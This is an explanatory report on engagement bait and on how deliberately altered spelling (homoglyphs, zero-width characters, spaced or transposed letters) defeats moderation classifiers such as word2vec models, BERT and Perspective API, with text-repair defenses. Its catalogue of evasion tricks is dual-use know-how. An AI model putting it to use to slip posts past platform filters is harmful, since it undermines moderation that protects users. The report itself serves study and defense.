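# Word vectors that withstand altered spelling, and their use in detecting engagement bait on social media

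## Engagement bait and the classifiers that look for it

Engagement bait is a social media post that asks for likes, comments, shares, votes or tags mainly so that more people will see it. Facebook gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" when it began to act against the practice in 2017. Platforms mostly respond by demoting such posts, which means leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. Facebook has far too many posts for human reviewers to check, so a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, has to pick out the bait.

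Posters can get around such a program by changing the spelling. A person can easily read "Plaese lîke adn sharê", but software trained only on normal spellings may not recognize the request. Researchers have worked on repairing the text before classification and on changing the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a classifier, so that a misspelled word's vector is still close to the original's. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) tried both methods on Facebook posts in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*. Bhalerao worked at New York University and the other three authors at Facebook.

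### What counts as bait

The public *Engagement Bait* guideline from Meta, Facebook's parent company, covers posts that explicitly ask people to like, comment, share, vote, tag or react in some other way. It exempts requests that serve a specific call to action, such as finding a missing person, raising money or circulating a petition. It also exempts posts that ask people to show where they stand on an issue, and urgent information about natural disasters.

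In casual use, people often group engagement bait with clickbait and rage bait. Facebook defined clickbait for publishers as content that lures people into following a link by creating false expectations of what is behind it, according to Press Gazette. Rage bait provokes anger to get people to respond, but it doesn't necessarily ask them for anything.

The exemptions make classification harder. "Please share" is bait under a picture of a puppy but legitimate under a picture of a missing child, even though the captions may be identical. The requests differ in purpose, which a text-based program can infer only from the surrounding words.

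### Why it pays to ask

Only a few of the many candidate posts fit at the top of a feed, so the platform ranks them by predicting which users will interact with which posts. In the ranking code that X, formerly Twitter, published in May 2026, a model estimates how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. The marketing news site PPC Land listed fifteen actions. Likes, replies, reposts and follows are among those that raise a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

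When Twitter first released part of its code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a file that appeared to contain the weights for each kind of interaction. Taken at face value, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author then answered as 75. Under those weights, a post that raises the predicted chance of a reply from 1 to 2 percent gains 0.27 points, the same as it would gain by raising the chance of a like by 54 percentage points. A prompt for replies, such as "Reply YES if you agree", takes only a few seconds to write. The numbers are old, and the center pointed out that the release lacked key parameters, so they don't show what the weights are today. But the 2026 code still adds up predicted interactions, so posts that reliably produce them will still tend to rise.

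In Staffordshire University's *Facebook, Engagement Baiting, And What Not To Do…* (2018), James Rowland described a cricket club whose Facebook page asked readers to "tag someone who might be interested" in an October 2017 post. The post reached over 2,000 people, while posts without such a request rarely reached 200. A tenfold difference gives a club reason to repeat the tactic, but this was one post on one page, and the news may simply have been more interesting that day.

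Provocative posts seem to draw a different mix of reactions than friendly ones. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of rage bait on Japanese X, found that replies and quotes grew faster on rage bait than on other posts, from the first few hours until several days later. The difference was smaller for reposts, and likes grew at almost the same rate in both groups. If X's ranking still gives replies more weight than likes, a post can reach more people because it is disliked.

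Some engagement bait is used in scams. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers 205,000 posts by 11,400 accounts on five platforms. About 18,700 of the posts were scams, and 4,597 of those, roughly a quarter, were classed as engagement bait. Most bait is more mundane. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* cites posts that tell people to comment "amen" or solve an easy sum, and notes that such posts regularly appear in Meta's own reports on its most widely viewed content.

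### The rules from 2017 to 2026

Facebook announced its crackdown on December 18, 2017 (Snopes, 2017). In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang explained that Facebook teams had reviewed and categorized hundreds of thousands of posts to inform a machine learning model that detects different types of bait. Facebook distinguished five types. The descriptions in the table are based on Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Demoting Engagement Bait*. The share and comment examples come from Facebook, and the other three were invented for this report.

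| Type | What the post asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote bait | Reactions, comments or shares that serve as votes | Heart for cats, laughing face for dogs |
| React bait | A reaction that shows how the reader feels | Like this if you miss summer |
| Share bait | Passing the post on to friends | Share with ten friends for a chance to win a car |
| Tag bait | Naming friends in the comments | Tag someone who is always late |
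| Comment bait | A set word, phrase, number or emoji | Comment "Yes" if you enjoy rock music |

That week, Facebook began demoting individual posts that used bait, both from people and from Pages, the public profiles that businesses and publishers run. Over the following weeks it added a stricter demotion for Pages that used bait systematically and repeatedly, which it delayed to give publishers time to change their habits. Facebook exempted posts asking for help, advice or recommendations from the start, and Silverman and Huang gave missing child reports, fundraising and requests for travel tips as examples.

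The first version handled only English. By April 4, 2018, Facebook had added Spanish, Arabic, French, Italian, German and Portuguese. It added seven more languages on April 26, including Mandarin, Hindi and Turkish, and another nine on June 25, for a total of 23. Facebook then extended the demotion to comments that contain bait on November 13, 2018, and to videos with bait in the audio on January 30, 2019. These two extensions mattered because a Page can easily move its request from the caption into the first comment or the audio.

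Facebook first published its full set of demotion rules in September 2021, with Meta's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021). According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company removed fourteen guidelines in July 2025, including those on low-quality comments, on Pages that its systems predict to be spam and on posts whose spread looks suspicious. Engagement bait was not among the fourteen. The size of a demotion depends on factors including the poster's earlier violations and the system's confidence in its prediction, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Users can strengthen many of Meta's demotions in their own feeds or turn them off (Meta, 2024).

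Meta's more recent campaigns targeted problems related to engagement bait. In April 2025, Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* announced measures against long captions stuffed with hashtags, captions unrelated to the picture, and networks of accounts that post the same material or coordinate fake engagement. Accounts with such captions would reach only their own followers and earn no money from their posts. The company did not mention engagement bait by name, and Engadget remarked that "amen" posts might not clearly fall under the new measures. In March 2026, Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* addressed copied material. Reels and posts that merely re-upload someone else's work, or add a border or a caption to it, lose reach, and accounts that mostly post such material may lose their income from the platform. This announcement did not specifically address asking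 for likes either. A creator who ends an original video with "comment YES" satisfies the originality rules but still falls under the older bait guideline.

*X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a rule that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced on July 16. Creators who solicit engagement three or more times, for example by posting "I'll follow everyone who replies", lose their place in X's revenue-sharing program, and X forwards their accounts to its policy team for suspension. X relies on its own AI system, Grok, to enforce the rule, and Bier said Grok had become more effective at catching violations.

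X stopped paying into that program on September 7, 2026, and began to move creators to a new one the next day. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* also forbids repeatedly telling users to like, reply, bookmark, follow or repost, but it drops the count of three and allows temporary as well as permanent removal. Payment now depends on how many Premium subscribers see an original post in their home feed. Digital Trends' *X’s creator payouts are changing, and original content is the new currency* reports the company's reasoning that the old system had led some creators to chase payouts. The new formula only partly weakens the motive for engagement bait. Views in the home feed depend on ranking, and ranking depends on predicted interactions, so a request for replies can still earn money for anyone the filter misses.

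Outsiders can't easily tell how often these filters make mistakes. Silverman and Huang called the 2017 system a machine learning model but gave no architecture, list of inputs or error rate. Bier's statement about Grok, as Hutchinson reported it, also gave no figures. In these announcements, neither company explained how confident its system must be before it acts, how many legitimate posts it flags by mistake, or how it handles altered spelling. It is also unclear whether any part of the 2017 model is still in use. Bhalerao and colleagues wrote that most production classifiers in the industry likely use engagement metrics, images and information about the user alongside the text. Their own classifier used only text. It is much simpler than whatever Meta or X now runs, so readers can follow a post through every step.

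### One post through a simple classifier

A tokenizer first splits each post into the units that the model works with. Bhalerao and colleagues lower-cased the text, split it into words and dropped punctuation and emoji, so the post "Please like and share" becomes the four tokens "please", "like", "and" and "share".

Next the classifier looks up each token in a table of word vectors. In the Facebook study each vector had 200 numbers. Two are enough to show the arithmetic, with values made up for the purpose:

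| Token | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| please | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| like | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| and | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| share | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Posts differ in length, but the next step requires an input of fixed size, so the classifier averages the vectors component by component. The resulting pair, (0.7, 0.2), represents the whole post.

Logistic regression turns this pair into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum z into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula

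p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the weights are 4 and −1 and the constant is −1.6. Then z = 4 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.2 − 1.6 = 1.0, and p, the post's score, is about 0.73. The platform compares this score with a cutoff it chooses, called the threshold. The post counts as bait and loses reach if the threshold is 0.5, but passes if it is 0.8.

The weights come from posts that people have labeled. In the Facebook study, two annotators judged each post independently, and a third cast the deciding vote when they disagreed. Training starts with arbitrary weights, computes p for each labeled post, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring p closer to the label, which is 1 for bait and 0 for anything else. After many passes, directions in the vector space that are typical of bait have positive weights.

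Averaging discards word order, so "Share and like, please" gets the same score as the original. Length does more harm. Adding four bland words to the post, each with the vector (0, 0.2), moves the average to (0.35, 0.2), which lowers z to −0.4 and the score to 0.40. The post then falls below a threshold of 0.5, even though it still contains the whole request. The lookup also needs an exact match, so a plain table with a row for "please" has none for "plaese".

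### How word2vec learns from neighboring words

Since 2013, a common source of the vectors in the table has been word2vec, a method by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. The relevant version here is the skip-gram model, which is based on the observation that words with similar uses appear near similar words. It needs a large amount of text but no labels.

Training begins by sliding a window along the text and pairing the word at its center with each neighbor in the window. With a window of two words on either side, "please like and share" yields ten pairs. "Like" is paired with "please", "and" and "share", while "please" is paired only with "like" and "and". The model then predicts the neighbor in each pair from the center word.

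It does so with a small neural network that has a single hidden layer. The input is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the position of the center word and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the first matrix of the network simply picks out one row, and that row is the word's vector. A second matrix holds another set of vectors, one for each word in its role as a neighbor. For a center word c with vector v_c and a possible neighbor o with vector u_o, the model sets the probability of o at

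P(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors position by position and adding up the products, and the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The probability is high when the two vectors point the same way.

All the vectors start out random. For each pair from the text, training moves v_c slightly toward the vector of the neighbor that occurred and away from the vectors of words that did not. "Like" and "share" both often appear near "please", "this" and "post", so training moves their vectors in similar directions, and over millions of pairs they end up closer together. After training, the rows of the first matrix serve as the word vectors, and the second matrix is usually discarded. Very frequent words such as "and" would otherwise dominate the pairs, so the method skips many of their occurrences.

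The vocabulary in the Facebook study came to roughly 77,000 words, so a word2vec table with 200 numbers per word would hold about 15 million numbers. Each word has one row, whatever it means in a given sentence. The "like" of "I like my new bike" and the "like" of "like this post" share a vector, and the classifier has to rely on the other words' vectors in the average to tell a statement from a request. Word2vec also doesn't use spelling, since a one-hot vector records only a word's position in the vocabulary. If "likee" occurs in the training text, it starts out as unrelated to "like" as any other word is.

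### Distance in spelling and distance in meaning

Two measures quantify that gap between spelling and meaning. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. The distance from "like" to "lime" is 1 (one substitution), and from "like" to "likes" it is also 1 (one insertion). From "like" to "lkie" it is 2, because swapping two adjacent letters doesn't count as a single step, even though it feels like one mistake to the person typing.

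Cosine distance compares vectors. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of vector a. Vectors that point the same way have distance 0 even if one is longer, vectors at a right angle have distance 1, and opposite vectors have distance 2. With the made-up numbers from the table, "like" and "share" are about 0.01 apart, and "like" and "and" about 0.29.

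Edit distance and similarity in use can give opposite results. "Like" and "share" are four edits apart but used in similar ways, while "like" and "lime" are one edit apart but unrelated. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 English dictionary words a single character away from "like", including "bike", "live" and "Nike". A filter that treated every near-spelling of "like" as a request for likes would wrongly flag many posts about bikes.

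### How to tell whether a classifier is any good

The bait post "Please like and share" scored 0.73, and its padded version, also bait, scored 0.40. Suppose that "The train was late again" scores 0.15 and that "Please share your tips for Lisbon", which is exempt because it asks for advice, scores 0.55.

The false positive rate is the share of ordinary posts that the classifier wrongly flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the Lisbon post but not the train post, so the rate is one in two, or 50 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the rate to zero. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the padded bait as well but still flags the Lisbon post, so no threshold classifies all four posts correctly with these scores.

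AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of bait caught against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a random bait post above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The four posts form four pairs of one bait post and one ordinary post. The bait scores higher in three of them, all but the pair with the padded post and the Lisbon post, so the AUC is 0.75. The text-only classifiers of Bhalerao and colleagues had similar AUCs, from 0.70 to 0.79, on unaltered Facebook posts.

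AUC is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how a filter would affect a real feed. If 1 percent of a million posts are bait, a classifier that catches 80 percent of the bait with a false positive rate of 2 percent flags 8,000 bait posts and 19,800 ordinary ones. A platform that reduces the reach of flagged posts would then be limiting ordinary posts about seven times in ten. It can raise the threshold to protect them, but then even a slight drop in a bait post's score may be enough to let it through.

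## How altered spelling defeats a text classifier

Changing a few characters can push a bait post's score below the threshold. Researchers call such a change a perturbation if the text stays readable. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of altered words that people have written online, distinguishes perturbations from adversarial texts, which must also change the label the classifier assigns. By that definition, "plaese" is a perturbation of "please" whether or not it changes the label.

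### Ten ways to alter "Please like and share"

Bhalerao and colleagues listed ten types of perturbation, drawn from earlier research and from altered public posts on Facebook. The table sorts them by what they damage. The last column shows how many of the three-letter sequences in "share" (sha, har and are) remain, which matters for classifiers that work with fragments of words.

| Damage to | Type | Example | Runs left in "share" |
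|---|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | Combined Unicode | A dot after every letter, as in s.h.a.r.e | 0 |
| Word boundaries | Space separation | Please l i k e and s h a r e | 0 |
| Word boundaries | Fake punctuation | Pleas.e lik,e and shar!e | 2 |
| Word boundaries | Random spaces | Pl ease lik e and sha re | 1 |
| Character identity | Replace Unicode | Pleãse lîke and sharê | 2 |
| Character identity | Tandem characters | PLE/\SE LIKE /\ND SH/\RE | 0 |
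| Character identity | Zero-width spaces | Please like and share, with an invisible character between letters | 0 |
| Letter order or choice | Transposition | Plaese like adn sahre | 0 |
| Letter order or choice | Neighboring key | Plwase lime and sharr | 2 |
| Letter order or choice | Vowel repetition and deletion | Pls likee nd sharee | 3 |

The tokenizer in the Facebook study ended a word at every non-word character, such as a space, a dot or an exclamation mark, so it turned "Pleas.e lik,e and shar!e" into seven tokens: "pleas", "e", "lik", "e", "and", "shar" and "e". With dots between all the letters, the phrase becomes eighteen single letters. A tokenizer could treat punctuation as part of the word, but then "share" and "share!" would be different words in ordinary posts. Bhalerao and colleagues found that this did more harm than the few split words.

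Changes to character identity work because a computer stores each character as a number. The Latin a is number 97 and the Cyrillic а is number 1072, so a program that compares numbers treats them as different letters, although they look the same in most fonts. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. In "SH/\RE", a slash and a backslash together look like a capital A, but a tokenizer that splits at symbols produces "sh" and "re". Zero-width characters take up no room on the screen. If one is inserted between each pair of adjacent letters in "share", a tokenizer that splits only at ordinary spaces keeps the word whole, but it now has nine characters instead of five and matches nothing in the vocabulary.

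Changes to the order or choice of letters look most like ordinary spelling mistakes. Some are so common that they may have little effect on the classifier. For example, a word table trained on Facebook posts probably has a row for "pls".

### What a word table loses

If a word is out-of-vocabulary, meaning it has no row in the table, the simple classifier from the previous section can skip it or use a single vector for all such words.

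If the classifier skips words it doesn't recognize, the effect depends on which words the poster altered. "Plaese lkie and sahre" leaves only "and", whose made-up vector was (0.1, 0.2). Then z = 4 × 0.1 − 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, and the score drops from 0.73 to 0.20. But the table's transposition example, "Plaese like adn sahre", leaves only "like", and the score rises to 0.85. It rises because the misspellings removed "and", which had lowered the average, as well as "please" and "share".

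A shared vector for unknown words at least indicates that a word is unfamiliar. But "plaese", "sahre" and a rare surname all get the same 200 numbers, so the classifier can't distinguish a disguised request from an unfamiliar name.

A wrong vector can do more harm than a missing one. The neighboring-key example turns "like" into "lime", which has its own row. The vector for a fruit then goes into the average, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. Random spaces have a similar effect when they split "please" into "pl" and "ease", since "ease" is also a word.

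### What character fragments keep

Some systems build a word's vector from its character n-grams, the runs of n consecutive letters inside it, so a word absent from the training data can still get a vector from familiar n-grams. With n = 3, "please" consists of ple, lea, eas and ase. Swapping the middle two letters gives "plaese", which consists of pla, lae, aes and ese and shares no n-grams with the original.

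Systems that also mark where a word begins and ends do slightly better. The markers add two pieces, one combining the start of the word with "pl" and the other combining "se" with the end. Both survive the swap, so two of six pieces remain. The position of the change also matters. "Lpease" keeps "eas" and "ase", and "pleasee" keeps all four of the original three-letter pieces.

Swapping two adjacent letters changes at most four of a word's three-letter pieces. A ten-letter word such as "engagement" has eight pieces, so at least half of them survive. The usual words in engagement bait, such as "like", "share", "vote" and "tag", are especially vulnerable because they have only one to three pieces each, and a single swap can change every piece.

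Bhalerao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this count. They used FastText, which computes word vectors from n-grams, to compare words' vectors before and after alteration. For words from Facebook posts, transposing letters moved a vector by 35 percent of the average distance between two random words, while repeating or deleting vowels moved it by 17 percent.

### How a subword tokenizer breaks a word

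BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Its tokenizer looks for the longest piece that matches the beginning of a word, cuts it off, and repeats the search on the rest. It splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", and the vectors of these two pieces together represent the word's meaning reasonably well.

The same procedure can split a misspelled word into misleading pieces. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) give the example of "nature" misspelled as "natuee". The vocabulary doesn't contain "natuee", so the procedure splits it into "nat", the longest piece that matches its beginning, followed by "ue" and "e". None of these pieces has much to do with nature. BERT takes the surrounding words into account, which the averaging classifier cannot do, but it has to start from the wrong pieces.

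Some types of spelling change do more damage than others. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found in *Adv-BERT* that inserting characters did the least damage, since the tokenizer often still finds most of the word. For example, it splits "robustnesss" into "robust", "ness" and "s". Hitting a wrong key did the most damage. "Inspird", with a d in place of the final e of "inspire", becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd". Deleting the space between two words is fairly harmless. *Catch Me If You Can* (2022), a study of altered tweets, attributes this to BERT's ability to split some joined words, such as "ridiculousweather", correctly.

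How a classifier treats accents can greatly affect how easily altered spelling defeats it. The common version of BERT that ignores capitals also strips accents from its input, so "sharê" becomes "share". RoBERTa, a later model from Facebook, works from the underlying bytes and keeps the accents. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tested an attack that only adds accents. On each of three tasks, it flipped the labels of between 1 and 13 percent of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, and at least 99 percent of those that RoBERTa had.

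### Typos, disguises and aimed edits

Someone who wants to escape a filter alters the words that give the post away but keeps them readable. Accidental typos don't target those words. In "Please like and share", a typo is about as likely to occur in "and" as in "like", and the writer may correct it before posting. A misspelling such as "sahre" can be accidental or deliberate, but hardly anyone accidentally types an invisible character between all the letters of a word.

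People sometimes alter spelling deliberately without trying to evade a filter, as when they write "pleeease" for emphasis. Some who do want to avoid detection have good reasons. Bhalerao and colleagues warned that people may alter text to protect themselves from surveillance in repressive regimes.

How much altered spelling misleads a classifier depends more on whether it changes the words that most affect the score than on the writer's intent. In the simple classifier, altering only "and" raises the score from 0.73 to 0.86, while altering only "share" lowers it to 0.65. A random edit may raise or lower the score. An attacker who targets specific words first estimates how much each word contributes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's inner workings,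 from black-box attackers, who see only its output for a given input. Both can target specific words, but black-box attackers need repeated attempts.

Sun and colleagues tested how much a typo's effect depends on which word it is in, using a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right 92.9 percent of the time on clean text. A single typo in the least influential word of each sentence reduced accuracy to 91.7 percent, one in a random word to 86.1 percent, and one in the most influential word to 69.0 percent. Even the random condition was harsher than everyday typing, because the program that inserted the typos tried several in the chosen word and looked for one that changed the classification.

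Typos in the words that most influence the model were also harder for people to notice. Ten volunteers had three seconds to look at each of 100 sentences. With five typos per sentence, they spotted an error in about 46 sentences when the typos were in random words, but in only 19 when they were in the most influential ones. Sun and colleagues suggested that readers more easily notice mistakes in very common words such as "the" and "it", which have little effect on the model.

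Enough random errors can still make a classifier perform much worse. Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters with neighbors on the keyboard and tested BERT on longer film reviews. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.93 on clean text to 0.79 with 5 percent of characters replaced and to 0.62 with 10 percent. At 5 percent, a little under a quarter of five-letter words contain an error. The score fell even though the training reviews contained errors at the same rate.

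The later Facebook test resembles random errors more than targeted ones. Bhalerao and colleagues altered every word of more than two characters in the test posts, using perturbations chosen at random from their ten types. A careless typist would make far fewer errors, but these were made without regard to which words the classifier relies on.

### Deceptive news and cyberbullying

*Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* (Glenski, Ayton and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of random changes to tweets. One replaced 25 percent of the characters in each tweet with homoglyphs, and the other replaced 25 percent of the words with words that had similar vectors. The tweets all included images and were posted by news accounts in 2016. The models classified them using the text, the image and counts of certain kinds of words. One task was to sort 54,500 tweets into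 trustworthy news, propaganda and disinformation, and the other was to sort 2,500 into clickbait, hoaxes, satire and conspiracy theories.

They concluded that character edits were the more successful attack. In the four-way task, the median error rate across their models was higher for character edits than for word edits. In the three-way task, the medians were similar, but the highest error rates came from character edits. Among models trained on unaltered tweets, the difference largely disappears. In the three-way task, those models made 33 to 36 percent more errors after character edits and 37 to 38 percent more after word edits. In the four-way task, their errors rose by anywhere from zero to about 50 percent for both kinds of edit.

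The two conditions also alter different shares of the words. Changing a quarter of all characters alters about 76 percent of five-letter words, while the other condition replaces only 25 percent of words. The study therefore doesn't show that altering a word's spelling does more harm than replacing the word. There is better evidence for a difference in the models' confidence, which tended to be lower on tweets with replaced words but stayed close to its maximum on tweets with homoglyphs. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers could therefore miss many tweets with homoglyphs.

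*Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* (Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite ranking. It used 2,218 Instagram posts and 970 posts from the former video service Vine, each with its comments, as well as 19,994 tweets. A program ranked the words in each text by their influence on the classifier, then replaced them with synonyms or swapped in homoglyphs until the verdict changed. Synonyms succeeded in up to 88 percent of attempts against a type of neural network called a GRU. The researchers gave 44 percent as the highest rate for homoglyphs, although their results table also includes a rate of 49 percent. CyberBERT, a version of BERT trained to detect bullying, was much more resistant, with success rates of 10 to 15 percent for synonyms and 8 to 10 percent for homoglyphs.

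This doesn't show that spelling changes are harmless, partly because some of the "synonyms" changed the meaning, whereas homoglyphs leave it intact. In one example the program replaced a crude insult to a president with "controversial". A classifier that no longer finds bullying there may be right, so 88 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often the attack fooled a model.

Second, the homoglyph results leave out the model most like a plain word table, a neural network that took its vectors from word2vec. Every altered word was out of vocabulary for this model, so the researchers considered the attack inapplicable and reported no success rate. But if a poster wants to keep the word "share" out of a classifier's input, putting it out of vocabulary achieves that.

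Juarez and colleagues also argued that character edits work better on short and simple texts, where each word matters more. Against the GRU, homoglyphs succeeded in 42 percent of attempts on tweets, which averaged 13 words, but in only 8 percent on the much longer Instagram texts. The Vine texts don't fit this pattern, since they averaged over 400 words and homoglyphs still succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. If the argument holds, a four-word post asking for likes would be easy to disguise.

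### Alterations that people really write

Most of these experiments used alterations that researchers invented. Le and colleagues instead collected alterations from 18 million sentences in nine datasets, including tweets, Reddit comments and search queries. They gave each word a code based on its sound, treating visually similar characters such as "o" and "0" as the same. They then grouped words that shared a code and were only a few edits apart, such as "Republican" and "republikan". The method, named ANTHRO, found more than 600,000 altered forms.

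People alter spelling in more inventive ways than the programs do. They hyphenate words ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters ("diiirty") and use capitals to add a second meaning ("democRATs"). Capitals have no effect on a classifier that converts all text to lower case, as the one in the Facebook study did, but they can affect RoBERTa, which distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters.

Le and colleagues then checked how many machine-made alterations of offensive words also occurred in real comments. For TextBugger, a well-known program that imitates typos, 52 percent of its versions of five common insults were each used by at least 50 different people on Reddit. With a longer list of insults, only 7 percent appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. For two programs based on accents and homoglyphs, the shares were 3 percent or less in both places. People who disguise "share" may have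 different habits from people who disguise insults, but these results suggest that a classifier's performance on invented alterations can be a poor guide to its performance on a real platform.

When Le and colleagues replaced influential words with human-written altered spellings, they changed 71 to 82 percent of BERT's verdicts and 78 to 93 percent of RoBERTa's. They also tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, on 200 toxic comments. Its precision, which here presumably means the share of comments it recognized as toxic, fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they altered half of each comment at random, and to 0.12 when they targeted influential words and also allowed TextBugger's spellings.

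An altered spelling is useful only if readers still understand it. Engagement bait in particular fails if readers cannot tell what to do. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) inserted altered spellings written by people into sentences and asked crowd workers whether the results were acceptable. The workers approved 1,339 of 1,707, or 78 percent, but rejected more than 30 percent of the sentences in which a word had lost letters or contained special characters. The need to be understood therefore limits how far a poster can alter spelling, but the limit is fairly generous.

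It is less clear how often people alter text to escape moderation. For *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2024 thesis, annotators judged 121 of 1,476 toxic sentences from four platforms, about 8 percent, to be intentionally altered. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied posts about romance games on Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. Of the distinct toxic expressions their model found, 40 percent on Weibo and 23 percent on Reddit involved slang, abbreviations or substitutions. These are percentages of expressions rather than posts, and much slang has nothing to do with moderation. Bhalerao and colleagues showed that altered bait exists on Facebook but didn't estimate how common it is.

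Results against a particular service can also go out of date quickly. Earlier researchers had reduced Perspective's score for a sentence containing "idiot" from 0.84 to 0.20 by writing "idiiot", and for one with "moron" from 0.80 to 0.13 by writing "mo.ron". When Ye and colleagues submitted the same altered sentences in 2022, the scores were 0.88 and 0.86. But human-written alterations still worked against the service in their tests.

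## Repairing the text before classification

A platform can undo many of these alterations before classifying a post. Only the classifier's copy changes, so readers still see what the poster wrote. Bhalerao and colleagues used two fixed rules that need no training. The Alternating Characters Defense (ACD) removes separators between letters, and Unicode Canonicalization (UC) replaces look-alike characters with plain ones.

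Together the rules cover five of the ten types of perturbation. ACD handles combined Unicode, space separation and zero-width spaces, and UC handles replaced Unicode and tandem characters. Bhalerao and colleagues relied on their word vectors to handle fake punctuation, random spaces, neighboring keys, transposition and vowel changes. On altered Facebook posts, every classifier that they tested both with and without the rules performed better with them.

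### Removing separators

ACD first repairs spacing by joining adjacent one-character fragments throughout the post. For example, it splits "Please l i k e and s h a r e" into "Please", four single letters, "and" and five single letters, then joins each run of letters to produce "Please like and share".

This step ignores word boundaries, so it turns "l i k e t h i s" into "likethis". It can also join words that belong apart. "Am I a bad friend?" would become "Am Ia bad friend?" because "I" and "a" are adjacent single characters. Requiring at least three single characters in a row would prevent that, but Bhalerao and colleagues mentioned no such minimum. The step does not repair "sha re", since neither piece is a single character.

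Next, ACD splits the post at the remaining spaces and checks each word for a repeated separator. In "l-i-k-e", the second, fourth and sixth characters are all hyphens, and deleting them leaves "like". The same step removes the dots from "s.h.a.r.e" and any invisible characters between letters. The separator must occur at least twice, so the rule skips words of fewer than three characters.

The exact condition is less clear. Bhalerao and colleagues described a check for words in which at least half of the characters are non-alphanumeric, meaning neither letters nor digits. But only three of the seven characters in "l-i-k-e" are hyphens. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, so the separators make up (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of the disguised word, which is always less than half. The researchers added that in the typical case in their experiments, all even-numbered or all odd-numbered characters were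 identical. That alternation must be what exposes "l-i-k-e". The two conditions disagree on some disguises:

| Disguised word | Non-alphanumeric characters | At least half? | Same separator in every second place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-i-k-e | 3 of 7 | No | Yes |
| -l-i-k-e | 4 of 8 | Yes | Yes |
| l--i--k--e | 6 of 10 | Yes | No |
| l-i.k+e | 3 of 7 | No | No |

A program that checks only for alternation would miss words with doubled hyphens or mixed separators. Turning all punctuation into spaces before joining single letters would repair every word in the table, but it would also join more letters that should stay separate, such as the two options in "A/B".

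### Replacing look-alikes

UC is a search-and-replace table with two parts. Bhalerao and colleagues wrote one part themselves, which maps 38 character combinations to 18 plain characters. A slash followed by a backslash becomes "A", so "SH/\RE" becomes "SHARE". Similarly, "()" becomes "o", which would turn "main()" in a programming post into "maino".

The other part maps single characters. It comes from the confusables list of the Unicode Consortium, which assigns codes to characters. A software developer writing as paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, put the list at about 6,565 entries. One entry maps the Cyrillic а to the Latin a.

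The list is meant for comparing names, not for rewriting text. If someone tries to register the account name "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, the website uses the list to convert both the new name and the existing one, and rejects the new name if the results match. Nobody has to read the converted names, so it doesn't matter if they look odd. The current version of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used" to normalize identifiers such as account names. The Facebook study used version 8.0.0 of the list, and an April 2015 draft of the standard for that version already had the same warning.

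Rewriting posts with the list causes problems similar to those it causes with identifiers. Capital I, lower-case l and the digit 1 look alike in many fonts, and the list maps all three to l. "LIKE" then becomes "LlKE", and after lower-casing "llke", which matches the classifier's row for "like" no better than a typo would. "Comment 1 for yes" becomes "Comment l for yes". Lower-casing the post first protects the capital I but not the digit. Bhalerao and colleagues described UC as a mapping to ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so they may not have changed characters that were already ASCII.

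Unicode also has a separate procedure, NFKC normalization, that turns decorative variants of a letter, such as the bold mathematical capitals some people paste into posts, into the ordinary letter. paultendo found 31 characters for which NFKC and the confusables list give different results. For the bold mathematical I, NFKC gives "I" and the list gives "l". Running NFKC first avoids these conflicts, because it replaces those characters before the program uses the list. The list is still needed, since NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged.

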